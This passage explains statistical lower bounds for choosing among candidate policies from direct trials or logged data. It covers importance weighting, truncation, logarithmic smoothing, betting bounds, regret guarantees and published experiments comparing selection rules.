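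Kuzborskij and colleagues tested an approximate lower bound based on empirical likelihood, which has the stated error probability δ only in the limit of infinite data. The bound was very close to the true value on average, but for small δ it exceeded the true value more often than δ allows. This failure matters most when comparing many policies, because the union bound then requires a small δ for each one, such as 0.0025 for each of 20 candidates.

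### Cutting off the largest weighted rewards

Thomas and colleagues dealt with the range by cutting it off. They replace every weighted reward Xᵢ = WᵢRᵢ that exceeds a threshold c by c itself. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the mean of the shortened values Yᵢ = min(Xᵢ, c) is also a lower bound on the policy's value. Since the Yᵢ lie between 0 and c, Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein inequality applies to them. With V for the sample variance of the Yᵢ, the lower bound for a single policy is

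average of the Yᵢ − √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The threshold applies to the product of weight and reward, so a record with a huge weight and no reward is unchanged. The records must be independent, but they can come from different logging policies. A company that has changed its system several times can therefore pool its logs, as long as it knows the probabilities used for each record.

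A high threshold c makes the range term large, and a low one discards too much of the reward. The user can't try many thresholds on the data and keep the best result, because the inequality holds only if c is fixed beforehand. Thomas and colleagues set aside a twentieth of the records, use them to predict which c will give the highest bound, and compute the bound from the rest. In the hill-climbing data, the best threshold was around 100, and this method gave the bound of 0.154 mentioned earlier.

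A union bound over N candidates replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(2N/δ) in both terms. With c = 20, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the range term is 0.017 for one candidate, 0.031 for 20 and 0.049 for 1,000. The variance term grows by a factor of only 1.7 between one candidate and 1,000. The range term therefore matters most when there are many candidates and they differ so much from the logging policy that they need a high threshold.

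The bound tends to be wider than necessary. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* reports a test of 95% bounds on samples of 20 to 2,000 draws from a skewed distribution that resembles weighted rewards. The truncated bound was never false in 100,000 trials, although the permitted error rate was 5%. The error rate of a bound based on Student's t distribution came close to 5% as the samples grew, but that bound has no guarantee for a given sample size. The paper avoids the union bound by using separate data to choose one policy before testing it.

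### Bounding the self-normalised estimate

Kuzborskij and colleagues found a way to bound the self-normalised estimate without cutting off any weights. For any x of at least 2, their lower bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−x):

v(π) ≥ B × (self-normalised estimate − ε) − √( x / (2n) ).

If the estimate minus ε is negative, or the whole right-hand side is, the bound is simply zero.

The width ε allows for chance in the recorded actions and rewards. It depends on how far the estimate could move if one record were replaced by a fresh one. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, the change is at most the old record's share of the total weight plus the new record's share. Squaring this sum, averaging over the possible replacements and adding up over the records gives a quantity V. With U for the average of V over the actions that the logging policy might have taken,

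ε = √( 2(V + U) (x + ½ ln(1 + V/U)) ).

V is of order 1/n if the candidate resembles the logging policy, and of order 1 if the two hardly ever take the same action.

The factor B corrects for the bias of the ratio. It compares n with the total weight that remains when the heaviest record is removed, and it is close to 1 if that total varies little. If the total can be small, B is well below 1, and the bound cannot exceed B, however high the estimate is. The last term, √(x/(2n)), accounts for the chance that the recorded situations were unusually favourable.

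V, U and B depend on the weights and not on the rewards, so the user can compute them by simulation. The simulation keeps the recorded situations, draws new actions from the logging policy, recalculates the weights, and averages over many rounds. It stops when an empirical Bernstein bound shows that the simulation error is small enough. Each check uses up some error probability. If the user checks after 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 rounds, the permitted error probability rises from 2e^(−x) to 32e^(−x). Compensating for this requires increasing x by 2.8, the same increase as for a list of policies 16 times as long.

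Anyone implementing the method should follow the theorem rather than the printed pseudocode. The pseudocode leaves out the replacement record's share, so when all the weights are equal, it computes a V that is a quarter of the value the proof requires.

For N candidates, x becomes x + ln N, and the chosen policy's value is at least its reported bound with probability 1 − 2e^(−x). For 20 candidates and δ = 0.05, x + ln N is ln(2N/δ), or 6.68. The logarithm appears only under square roots, so no term grows in proportion to ln N. But the constants are large. With 1,000 records and 20 candidates, ε is 0.34, six times Hoeffding's width, even for a candidate identical to the logging policy.

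The theorem also applies to fewer problems than its first version did. The original proof relied on an inequality that requires the weighted sum of rewards to rise whenever a weight rises. That isn't guaranteed, because a different weight means a different action, which may earn a different reward. The current version of the paper corrects the proof by assuming that in every situation exactly one action earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. Labelling images fits this assumption because each image has one right label, but advertising doesn't, because a visitor might click on either of two advertisements or on neither. Whether the original inequality holds more generally is an open question.

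The correction makes B smaller. Kuzborskij and colleagues describe the difference as minor, and in most of their tests B stayed above 0.9. On the Yeast data set, which has 1,484 records, B fell from 0.82 to 0.56 for one candidate, so that candidate's bound could not have exceeded 0.56, however high its estimate.

### Logarithmic smoothing

Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, reduce large weighted rewards gradually instead of cutting them off. They work with costs, which are negative rewards. In terms of rewards between 0 and 1, their estimate is

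v̂_λ = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/λ) ln(1 + λWᵢRᵢ),

where λ is a positive number that the user fixes in advance. With λ = 0.032, a weighted reward of 0.222 hardly changes, one of 8 counts as 7.1, and one of 1,000 counts as 110.

Sakhi and colleagues derived a family of bounds that use the averages of the weighted reward, its square, and as many higher powers as the user wants. They then looked for the estimate that makes each bound as tight as possible. This estimate cuts off weighted rewards at 1/λ if the bound stops at the square, and it is the logarithmically smoothed estimate if the bound includes all powers.

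The bound itself has a short proof. On average, 1 + λWᵢRᵢ equals 1 + λv, where v is the policy's value. Because the records are independent, the product of these terms over all n records is (1 + λv)ⁿ on average. By Markov's inequality, the product is N/δ times as large as that with probability at most δ/N. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 + λv) is at most λv, gives

v ≥ v̂_λ − ln(N/δ) / (λn)

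for all N candidates at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Solving for v without the last simplification gives a slightly higher bound. No limit on the weights is needed, and the rewards can be random, as long as they are never negative.

The deduction ln(N/δ)/(λn) is the same for every candidate, so pessimistic selection chooses the candidate with the highest smoothed estimate. For a given λ, the number of candidates N affects the reported bound but not the choice. The selection is cautious because smoothing lowers the estimates of candidates with large weights more than those of others.

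Unlike the truncated and self-normalised bounds, this one comes with a limit on the regret. Write L for ln(2N/δ) and define

S_λ = E[ (WR)² / (1 + λWR) ]

for the best candidate on the list. This is roughly the average squared weighted reward, reduced where the weights are extreme. With probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate's smoothed estimate is more than L/(λn) above its value, and the best candidate's is no more than λS_λ + L/(λn) below its value. The chosen candidate has the highest smoothed estimate, so its value can be lower than the best one by at most the sum of these two errors:

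regret ≤ λS_λ + 2 ln(2N/δ) / (λn).

Only the best candidate's weights matter here, so adding a policy that differs greatly from the logging policy does no harm beyond raising N by one.

How the cost grows with N depends on the choice of λ. If the user always takes λ = 1/√n, the second term is 2 ln(2N/δ)/√n, which grows in proportion to ln N. If the user takes λ = √(2 ln(2N/δ)/n) instead, the second term equals λ, and the guarantee becomes

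regret ≤ (1 + S_λ) √( 2 ln(2N/δ) / n ),

in which the square root of the logarithm appears. The table applies both choices to 10,000 records with δ = 0.05, taking the two-action candidate with weights of 8 and 0.222 as the best on the list.

| Candidates | Regret limit with λ = 1/√n | Regret limit with λ set using N |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.175 | 0.164 |
| 1,000 | 0.254 | 0.198 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.392 | 0.240 |

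For 20 candidates the choice hardly matters, but for a million it reduces the limit by more than a third. Setting λ this way doesn't weaken the guarantee, because N is known before the user looks at the rewards. Trying several values of λ and reporting the best bound weakens the guarantee unless the user counts each value as a further candidate.

The ideal λ also depends on S_λ, which the user doesn't know because it depends on the best policy's rewards. A λ that suits one candidate may be far too small or too large for another.

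### A betting bound that adapts to each candidate

Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, avoid the choice of λ by returning to the betting game that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas used. To test a possible value m, the gambler now stakes a fraction b of the money on each record and keeps the rest as cash. A weighted reward Y multiplies the gambler's wealth by

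1 − b + bY/m.

The gambler loses at most the stake, so the wealth can never become negative, however large Y is. The game therefore needs no upper limit on Y, which makes it suitable for importance weights. As before, the user can apply Ville's inequality to rule out any m at which the gambler's wealth reaches N/δ, and the lower bound is the smallest m that remains.

Logarithmic smoothing is a special case of this game. Its proof uses the ratio (1 + λY)/(1 + λm) for each Y, which equals the gambler's return for a stake of b = λm/(1 + λm). Fixing λ in advance amounts to fixing the stake before seeing how the candidate's rewards vary.

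Ryu and colleagues instead divide the initial unit among all possible stakes between 0 and 1 and let each part grow separately. Thomas Cover published this strategy, the universal portfolio, in 1991 for investing in shares. Because the best constant stake receives part of the money, the total after n records is at least the wealth from that stake divided by √(π(n + 1)), where π is the number 3.14. For 1,000 records the divisor is 56, so not knowing the best stake loosens the bound by no more than making the list of policies 56 times as long would. In their experiments, Ryu and colleagues used a simpler version, which finds the best stake in hindsight and divides its wealth by the same number.

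Their selection theorem limits the regret in terms of Ṽ, the variance of the best policy's weighted reward, and v*, that policy's value. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the regret is at most the larger of

√( 48 Ṽ F / n ) and 12 v* F / n, where F = ln( √(π(n + 1)) / δ′² ).

The paper prints δ′ as N/δ, but this must be upside down. With 10,000 records, 20 candidates and δ = 0.05, it would make F negative and the square root meaningless, and adding candidates would lower F further. A later optimisation formula has δ/N in the corresponding place, and the theorem makes sense with δ′ = δ/N. F is then ln √(π(n + 1)) + 2 ln(N/δ), or 17.2 in this case. The notation section also mistakenly defines the symbol for "the larger of" as "the smaller of".

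For large n, the betting guarantee scales with the best policy's standard deviation. Logarithmic smoothing's guarantee scales with 1 + S_λ, which is close to an average square. If the spread of the weighted rewards doubles, the betting guarantee roughly doubles, while the smoothing guarantee roughly quadruples unless the user has adjusted λ. At moderate sample sizes, the constants can offset this advantage. With 10,000 records and the two-action candidate as the best of 20, a sharper form of the theorem for large samples limits the regret to about 0.17 with 95% probability, compared with 0.16 for logarithmic smoothing.

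All these bounds concern the average reward, but a hospital may care more about the patients who fare worst. Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, use importance weights to estimate the whole distribution of a policy's rewards and bound the error of that estimate, again without a limit on the weights. The user can then calculate a bound on, for example, the average over the worst 10% of outcomes. They assume the worst possible reward in situations where the logging policy never takes the candidate's action, so the bound stays finite even for policies that the logs cover only in part.

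### How the bounds compare on the same data

In 2024, Sakhi and colleagues compared several bounds on kropt, a classification dataset of chess endgame positions. They treated each position as a situation and each possible label as an action. The right label earned a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and every other label did so with probability 0.2. A deliberately faulty logging policy produced the data. The policy under evaluation almost always chose the right label, so its value was about 0.80. The table shows how far each lower bound fell below the true value, as a fraction of that value.

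| Records | Self-normalised | Empirical Bernstein, weights cut off | Implicit exploration | Logarithmic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.917 | 0.373 | 0.362 |
| 1,024 | 0.794 | 0.554 | 0.226 | 0.213 |
| 4,096 | 0.472 | 0.327 | 0.126 | 0.117 |
| 16,384 | 0.257 | 0.138 | 0.041 | 0.035 |

Implicit exploration, a bound by Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini, adds a small constant to the logging probability so that dividing by the sum can't produce an enormous weight. Sakhi and colleagues proved that, for the same λ, the lower bound from logarithmic smoothing is always at least as high as the one from implicit exploration. With 16,384 records, the gaps correspond to lower bounds of about 0.59 for the self-normalised method, 0.69 for empirical Bernstein, and 0.77 for both implicit exploration and logarithmic smoothing. The order was similar in about 500 further combinations of data sets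 and policies.

Sakhi and colleagues, who developed logarithmic smoothing, ran this comparison themselves, and the random rewards violate the assumption behind the corrected self-normalised bound. The figures are also for a single policy, so they don't include the union bound correction for several candidates. Sakhi and colleagues set λ to 1/√n, so with 16,384 records, correcting for 20 candidates would lower the smoothing bound by ln(20)/128, or 0.023, from 0.77 to about 0.75.

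The two-action example shows how much the result depends on the candidate. The next table gives 95% lower bounds from 1,000 records. The first three columns of figures are for the version that writes a test first with probability 0.8, which has an estimated value of 0.66. The last column is for a candidate identical to the logging policy, assuming 950 of the 1,000 records were successes. The empirical Bernstein row also gives the truncated bound with its threshold at the largest weight, ignoring the records the user would set aside to choose the threshold. The betting row uses the simpler version of the betting bound.

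| Bound | Estimate 0.66, 1 candidate | Estimate 0.66, 20 candidates | Estimate 0.66, 1,000 candidates | Estimate 0.95, 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.91 |
| Logarithmic smoothing, λ = 1/√n | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Logarithmic smoothing, λ set using N | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Betting | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.91 |

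For an estimate of 0.66, the self-normalised formula would give a lower bound of about 0.12 with one candidate and zero with 20, though the formula's assumption doesn't hold here.

Logarithmic smoothing gives the best bound for the candidate with large weights if λ takes the length of the list into account. With λ = 1/√n, it gives the worst bound for the candidate that behaves like the old agent, lower even than Hoeffding's. This could distort a selection, because the reported bound for a safe and well-documented policy would be 0.20 below its estimate. The betting bound is close to the best in every column because its stake adapts to each candidate's data.

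Even the best of these methods gives a much looser bound from 1,000 logged records than a direct trial would from 1,000 runs. If the team ran the version estimated at 0.66 and saw 660 successes, the exact binomial lower bound, adjusted for 20 candidates, would be about 0.62, compared with 0.45 from the logs.

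## Picking a policy and stating what is guaranteed

Once the team has a lower bound for every candidate, from direct trials or from logs, it picks the candidate with the highest bound and reports that bound. Write v̂ᵢ for candidate i's estimate, wᵢ for its width at error probability δ/N, and Lᵢ = v̂ᵢ − wᵢ for its lower bound. If c is the chosen candidate, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

v_c ≥ L_c.

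The best value on the list is at least v_c, so the reported bound is also a lower bound on that best value, as Chernozhukov and colleagues note.

### One guarantee for every possible pick

Because all N bounds hold together, the team can choose the version with the highest estimate, the cheapest to run, or the easiest for its engineers to maintain. Suppose the highest bound is 0.585, and a version that costs half as much to run has a bound of 0.575. After seeing both bounds, the team can deploy the cheaper version and promise a value of at least 0.575 with the same 95% confidence.

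Choosing a version to deploy is therefore separate from choosing a number to report, except that the number must be the deployed version's own simultaneous bound. That version's ordinary 95% bound is not valid after selection, and neither is the highest bound in the table if it belongs to another version.

Pessimistic selection gives the team the highest value it can guarantee. The gain over greedy selection, which picks the highest estimate, is large when some candidates have much wider bounds than others. Chernozhukov and colleagues compare American social programmes for adults by their benefit per dollar of net government cost. Their candidates are all the ways of dividing a budget among eight programmes. This list is infinite, so they calculate the widths from the joint distribution of the errors instead of using the union bound. The highest estimate, 1.39, belongs to a package of support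 services meant to raise employment, and its standard error is 1.11. A greedy planner would put the whole budget there and could guarantee no more than −2.14 per dollar. The allocation with the highest lower bound, 1.04, puts 97% of the budget into Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, for single adults, and nearly all the rest into job training. Its estimate is 1.17, which is 0.22 lower than the greedy choice's, but its guarantee is 3.18 higher.

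### How much the choice can cost

The team needs an upper bound on the regret to judge how good the choice was. Let b be the best candidate, and suppose all the lower bounds hold.

1. v_b − v_c ≤ v_b − L_c, because the chosen candidate's value is at least its bound.
2. v_b − L_c ≤ v_b − L_b, because no candidate has a higher bound than the chosen one.
3. v_b − L_b = w_b + (v_b − v̂_b), by the definition of L_b.

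Putting these together,

regret ≤ w_b + (v_b − v̂_b).

The regret is at most the best candidate's width plus the amount by which its estimate falls short of its true value. The union bound increases the width, but bounding the shortfall doesn't require one. The true values determine which candidate is best, regardless of the data, so the shortfall is the error of one fixed candidate, even though the team doesn't know which one. An ordinary confidence limit with error probability β is enough to bound it, and the resulting regret bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ − β.

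Suppose the best of the 20 versions succeeds 60% of the time and each version had 1,000 runs. Under the normal approximation, the width is 2.807 standard errors, or 0.0435, and with probability 95% the shortfall is at most 1.645 standard errors, or 0.0255. The regret is then at most 0.069 with probability at least 90%. With 1,000 versions, the limit would rise to 0.086, entirely because of the larger width.

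Chen and colleagues prove a simpler version, in which an upper bound for every candidate also holds. The shortfall is then at most w_b as well, so the regret is at most twice the best candidate's width. They also state the bound for a fixed set of n records, each showing the result of one option. If the best option accounts for a share p of the records, the number of records needed for a given regret grows in proportion to 1/p, however the remaining records are divided among the other options.

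The three steps don't require b to be the best candidate, so Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, compare the chosen policy with any candidate that is well measured in the data. Suppose the best of 20 versions has a value of 0.70 but only 50 runs, and another has a value of 0.65 and 1,000 runs. Using the best version for the comparison limits the chosen version's shortfall from the best to about 0.29. Using the other version gives a limit of about 0.12, which is 0.067 for that version plus the 0.05 difference in value between it and the best. The team can rely on the smaller limit, so the guarantee is still useful when the best version is poorly tested, as long as a well-tested version is nearly as good.

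Greedy selection has a similar guarantee with a different width in it. Let g be the candidate with the highest estimate. Its regret is

v_b − v_g = (v_b − v̂_b) + (v̂_b − v̂_g) + (v̂_g − v_g).

The middle term is zero or negative, because g has the highest estimate. The last term is the amount by which the greedy pick's estimate is too high, and it is at most w_g when all the lower bounds hold. Therefore

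regret ≤ w_g + (v_b − v̂_b).

The greedy limit includes the width of the version that scores highest. Before the test, the team knows only that this width is no larger than the largest on the list. If 19 versions have 1,000 runs each and one has 50, the largest width is about 0.19, and the limit rises from 0.069 to about 0.22. If all the widths are equal, greedy and pessimistic selection pick the same version and have the same guarantee.

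An example from Chen and colleagues shows that the problem can persist however much data the user collects. One option has a value of 1 and the other a value of 0, and each observation has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The data contain one observation of the worse option, and the rest are of the better one. However many observations the better option has, the single observation of the worse one exceeds the better option's average with probability at least 0.075, and greedy selection then loses a full unit of value. With Chen and colleagues' penalty and δ = 0.05, pessimistic selection subtracts about 3.2 from the single observation. When the better option has plenty of data, that observation must therefore exceed about 4.2 for the worse option to win, which has a probability of about 14 in a million.

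Chernozhukov and colleagues cover both rules, and everything between them, with one formula. Suppose the user deducts k standard errors from each estimate and picks the highest result. Let s_b be the best candidate's standard error, s_max the largest on the list, and q the number of standard errors that no candidate's overestimate exceeds, except with probability β. The best candidate's own shortfall is at most z standard errors with the same probability. The regret is then at most

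s_b (z + k) + s_max × max(q − k, 0).

Greedy selection has k = 0. Raising k by one unit adds s_b to the limit on regret and, until k reaches q, subtracts s_max. Since s_max is at least as large as s_b, the guarantee never gets worse as k rises from 0 to q. Beyond q, raising k only increases the limit. So k = q, the deduction that makes all the bounds hold at once, is also a sensible choice for limiting regret. But the rule with the better guarantee may not make better choices in practice.

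These limits contain the best candidate's width and error, which the team can't look up without knowing which candidate is best. To compute a bound on the regret after the test, the team also needs upper bounds. The survey *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes decisions reported with the largest regret possible if every value lies in a range consistent with the data. For a list of candidates, this is the highest upper bound among the candidates not chosen, minus the chosen candidate's lower bound. With 20 versions there are 40 bounds, so each gets an error probability of 0.00125. If the chosen version scored 0.629 and the runner-up 0.622, the regret is at most 0.668 − 0.583, or about 0.09. These scores are typical when all 20 versions have the same value, and the true regret is then zero.

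### When extra candidates change the pick

A longer list increases the deduction for every candidate, and increases it most for the least precise ones. If all the widths are equal, they grow by the same amount, so the order of the candidates doesn't change.

Suppose about 130 runs of version A give an estimate of 0.70 with a standard error of 0.04, and about 570 runs of version B give an estimate of 0.65 with a standard error of 0.02. The table gives their lower bounds for δ = 0.05, using the normal approximation.

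| Candidates on the list | Standard errors deducted | Bound for A | Bound for B | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.960 | 0.622 | 0.611 | A |
| 8 | 2.498 | 0.600 | 0.600 | A, by a hair |
| 9 | 2.539 | 0.598 | 0.599 | B |
| 20 | 2.807 | 0.588 | 0.594 | B |

A's score is 0.05 higher than B's and its standard error is 0.02 larger, so B overtakes A when the deduction exceeds 0.05/0.02, or 2.5 standard errors. Adding the other 18 candidates changes the pick from A to B, even if they all score around 0.20 and the team has learned nothing new about A or B. A stricter δ has the same effect, because the size of the deduction depends only on δ/N. With two candidates and δ = 0.005, the bounds are again 0.588 for A and 0.594 for B.

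Whether the switch to B is a defect depends on what the team wants. If it wants the version with the higher value, the switch makes no sense. For a team with no prior knowledge of the two versions, the probability that A is better, given the data, is about 87%, and the 18 bad versions don't change that. Someone who prefers B could even get it chosen by adding worthless versions to the list. If the team wants to guarantee as high a value as possible, the switch is correct, because 0.594 is the highest value it can guarantee with 20 simultaneous bounds.

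A long list is also a good reason to trust A's score less, but only if the other candidates were serious contenders. The highest of 20 similar scores is more likely to be highest by luck than the higher of two. The deduction depends on the number of candidates and not on how good they are, so it is just as large when the other candidates had no real chance of being the best.

The team has several ways to avoid the switch.

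- It can remove weak candidates before the test, using earlier data or judgement.
- It can divide δ unequally in advance. If A and B get 0.0225 each and the other 18 share the remaining 0.005, the bounds for A and B are 0.620 and 0.610, and A wins.
- It can pick with a fixed deduction, such as 1.645 standard errors, however long the list is, and then report the simultaneous bound of the version it picked. It would pick A and promise 0.588, which is only 0.006 less than the highest possible promise.
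- It can put a mixture on the list. A policy that sends each task to A or B at random, with equal probability, has an estimate of 0.675. If the errors of A and B are independent, its standard error is 0.022. Its bound on a list of 21 is 0.612, higher than that of either version alone.

Chernozhukov and colleagues found the same benefit when they mixed programmes for young people. Head Start, a preschool programme, had the highest estimate and a lower bound of 0.48. A roughly equal split between Head Start and a college grant raised the bound to 0.76.

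If the lowest scorers are deleted after the test, N must still count them. Chernozhukov and colleagues give a valid way to screen candidates with the same data by reserving part of δ for the screening. In their example, one policy has an estimate of 1.00, 99 others have 0.50, and every standard error is 0.02. Screening removes all 99, cuts the deduction from 3.283 to 1.695 standard errors, and raises the reported bound from 0.934 to 0.966.

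The method removes only policies that are far behind the leader and precisely measured. With three policies and equal standard errors, a policy has to be about 11.6 standard errors below the leader to be removed. When the two weaker policies had standard errors of 0.40, screening removed neither, and attempting it raised the deduction slightly, from 2.121 to 2.164.

### Replacing a policy already in use

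Often the team already has a version in service and wants to know whether to replace it. Its value may be known from long use. Chernozhukov and colleagues treat a policy with a known value as a candidate with a standard error of zero, so its lower bound is its value and it needs no share of δ. The team replaces the current version only if a new one has a higher lower bound, so the probability of switching to something worse is at most δ. If the best bound among the 20 new versions is 0.585, the team should replace a version known to succeed 57% of the time and keep one known to succeed 60%.

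The option of deploying nothing works in the same way. The team sets the lowest success rate that would make an agent worth having, and deploys nothing if no bound reaches it. Deploying nothing doesn't show that all the candidates are bad, because the test may have been too small. By the regret calculation, the highest bound is at least v_b − w_b − (v_b − v̂_b). With 1,000 runs per version and a best version that succeeds about 60% of the time, that version's success rate must therefore exceed the threshold by about 0.069 for the team to be 95% sure of deploying something.

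If the team has only an estimate for the current version, comparing lower bounds doesn't show that a new version is better. *StepCOPS* (2026), which uses lower bounds to choose among language-model policies, notes that the selected policy's guaranteed level is at least as high as the baseline's guaranteed level, but not necessarily higher than the baseline's true level. Suppose the current version succeeded in 65 of 100 runs. If 21 bounds must hold at once, its lower bound is about 0.515. A new version that succeeded in 629 of 1,000 runs has a lower bound of about 0.585 and would replace it, even though the current version has the higher estimate. The team could guarantee a higher success rate after the switch, but it would have no evidence that the new version is better.

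Separate bounds show an improvement only if the new version's lower bound exceeds the current version's upper bound, which is a demanding test. If the current version succeeded in 600 of 1,000 runs, its upper bound is about 0.644, and a new version would have to score about 0.685 to pass.

The team can do much better by running both versions on the same tasks and bounding the average difference directly. For each task it records +1 if only the new version succeeded, −1 if only the current one did, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the new version solved 650 of 1,000 tasks and the current one solved 600, including 80 that only the new version solved and 30 that only the current one solved. The average difference is 0.05, with a standard error of 0.0104. With 20 new versions to compare, each difference gets an error probability of 0.0025. The lower bound on this difference is 0.021, which is above zero,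 so the new version is better. If the same scores had come from two separate sets of 1,000 tasks, the standard error would be 0.0216 and the lower bound −0.011.

The result also holds without the normal approximation. Adding 1 to each difference gives a nonnegative score, so the betting bound for logged data applies. A gambler testing the hypothesis of no improvement ends with about 2,400 units, more than the 400 needed to rule it out for one of 20 candidates.

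Paired differences also work with logged data. If the logging policy is the one in use, each record contributes (W − 1)R, its weighted reward minus its plain reward. In the earlier logs, the old agent wrote a test first with probability 0.1. For a candidate that would do so with probability 0.2, the estimated improvement is 0.02 with a standard error of 0.009, while the candidate's estimated value has a standard error of 0.019. For the candidate that would do so with probability 0.8, the standard errors are 0.061 for improvement and 0.064 for value. Pairing therefore helps most with small changes to the current policy, and the candidate with the highest lower bound on improvement may not have the highest lower bound on value.

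*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a complete rule. Each candidate policy draws several answers from a language model and keeps the one that a scoring program rates highest. The current policy draws only one. Drawing more answers can lower the true quality, because it raises the chance of finding an answer that the scoring program overrates. For each number of draws, they compute a simultaneous lower bound on the improvement over a single draw. They choose the number with the highest bound, or stay with a single draw if no bound is above zero. The chosen policy is then at least as good as the current policy with probability 1 − δ, apart from an error that vanishes as the number of records grows. In their tests, this rule made fewer harmful choices than taking the highest estimate.

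### What the guarantee leaves open

The chosen policy may not be the best candidate. Kuzborskij and colleagues' theorem supports only the reported bound, although they write that their rule guarantees the best-performing policy in the given set. The team could show that the chosen policy is the best only if its lower bound were at least as high as every other candidate's upper bound, which seldom happens when several candidates are close. Even the best candidate may be poor, and regret would not reveal this because it compares only the policies on the list.

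The probability 1 − δ applies to the procedure, not to the particular bound the team reports. Suppose all 20 versions succeed 60% of the time. The reported bound is true if it is at or below 0.60, which happens in at least 95% of tests, and false otherwise. A team that sees a bound of 0.61 therefore can't conclude that it is true with probability 95%. If earlier versions have never done better than 60%, the team has reason to think the probability is lower.

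This matters when people hear only about the successes. Imagine 100 teams that each test 20 such versions and announce a result only if their bound exceeds 0.60. About five teams would announce a result, and all five would be wrong, even though each of the 100 teams kept its chance of error to 5%.

A reported lower bound can also be true but too low to be useful. The value must lie between 0 and 1, so a bound close to zero rules out almost nothing. The selection rule still picks a candidate in such cases, but when the widths subtracted from the estimates are much larger than the differences between the estimates, it favours the most precisely measured one. In logged data, that is usually the candidate most like the logging policy. If the user replaces negative bounds with zero, all the candidates may tie.

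*Depth or Description?* (2026) reports an extreme case from a study of policies that decide which information to acquire. The bounds were based on 111 rows of validation data, and between 6.0 and 7.2 was subtracted from each candidate's estimated value, which was on a scale from 0 to 1. Every lower bound was therefore below −5, and the paper concludes that a bound of this size "decides nothing". Running the candidates directly on the validation data led to choices within 2.8 percentage points of the best.

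## Whether picking by the lower bound finds better policies

A better regret bound doesn't prove that pessimistic selection picks better policies. Pessimistic and greedy selection can pick different policies only when some confidence intervals are wider than others, as they usually are with logged data. Experiments from 2021, 2024 and 2025 compared selection rules on such data.

All three experiments turn classification datasets into logs, as in the chess comparison, treating each example as a situation and each possible label as an action. Because the researchers know the correct labels, they can calculate each candidate's true value, which is impossible with ordinary logs.

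### Experiments on logged data

In 2021, Kuzborskij and colleagues had each selection rule choose among three policies: an ideal policy that nearly always picked the right label, one trained to maximise an importance-weighted estimate of value, and one trained to maximise a self-normalised estimate. The logging policy was usually wrong on two of the labels. They divided δ by 3 and averaged the chosen policy's true reward over ten trials. The table gives the results on artificial data with five labels, where the best candidate earned 1.000.

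| Selection rule | 5,000 records | 10,000 records | 20,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised lower bound | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Smoothed-weight lower bound | 0.710 | 0.837 | 0.900 |
| Doubly robust lower bound | no choice | 0.837 | 0.941 |
| Doubly robust estimate | 0.896 | 0.871 | 0.951 |
| Empirical likelihood bound (approximate) | 0.844 | 0.819 | 0.883 |

The smoothed-weight bound limits the weights in the same way as implicit exploration. The doubly robust estimate uses the weighted records to correct a model's reward predictions. "No choice" means the bounds were too loose to rank the candidates. Another bound, based on Chebyshev's inequality, was too loose to rank them at any of the three sample sizes.

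The self-normalised bound picked the best policy in every trial. But the smoothed-weight bound did worse than the doubly robust estimate at every sample size, so using a lower bound was not enough to beat a plain estimate. There were also only ten trials. At 5,000 records, the doubly robust estimate's result had a standard deviation of 0.187 across trials, so its average has a standard error of about 0.06, and its shortfall of 0.104 is less than two standard errors.

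The differences were larger on eight real datasets with 1,484 to 28,056 records. Policies picked by the self-normalised bound earned 0.90 or 0.91 on all of them. Policies picked by the doubly robust estimate earned between 0.21 and 0.79 on seven and matched those picked by the self-normalised bound only on the largest. The smoothed-weight bound did well on five datasets, but its picks earned only 0.70 to 0.75 on the other three. The doubly robust bound gave no basis for choosing a policy on three of the eight, and the Chebyshev bound gave none on seven.

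Two details make the real-data results harder to interpret. First, every bound was vacuous on two of the datasets at the planned δ of 0.01, so Kuzborskij and colleagues raised δ to 0.05 there. Second, the ideal policy picked the right label with a probability above 0.99, so an average reward of 0.91 is below the best possible. Nine nearly perfect picks and one very bad one would produce that average and the reported standard deviation of 0.27. The same figures recur for several rules and datasets, so the cause may lie in the trials rather than in any one rule.

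Sakhi and colleagues ran a larger test in 2024, with ten random repetitions on each of 11 datasets, for 110 scenarios. The candidates were an ideal policy, two learned policies, and the faulty logging policy. Rewards were random, as in their chess comparison. They used 20% of each dataset to train the learned policies, 50% to choose among the four candidates, and the remaining 30% to measure the policies' true values. The percentages below come from the counts in the paper's appendix.

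| Selection rule | Worse than the logging policy | In between | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance-weighted estimate | 10% | 22% | 68% |
| Self-normalised estimate | 9% | 14% | 77% |
| Self-normalised lower bound | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Empirical Bernstein bound, weights cut off | 0% | 91% | 9% |
| Second-moment bound, rewards cut off | 0% | 68% | 32% |
| Implicit exploration bound | 0% | 27% | 73% |
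| Logarithmic smoothing bound | 0% | 22% | 78% |

No pessimistic rule chose a policy worse than the logging policy, while each of the plain estimates did so in about one scenario in ten. This record is less impressive than it looks, because the logging policy was one of the candidates. Its importance weights all equal 1, which keeps its bound narrow, so a rule with loose bounds can avoid harm by always choosing it. The paper has no separate group for scenarios where a rule picked the logging policy, so it presumably counts them in the middle group, which it labels "better". If so, a rule that always kept the logging policy would have had the same results as the self-normalised bound.

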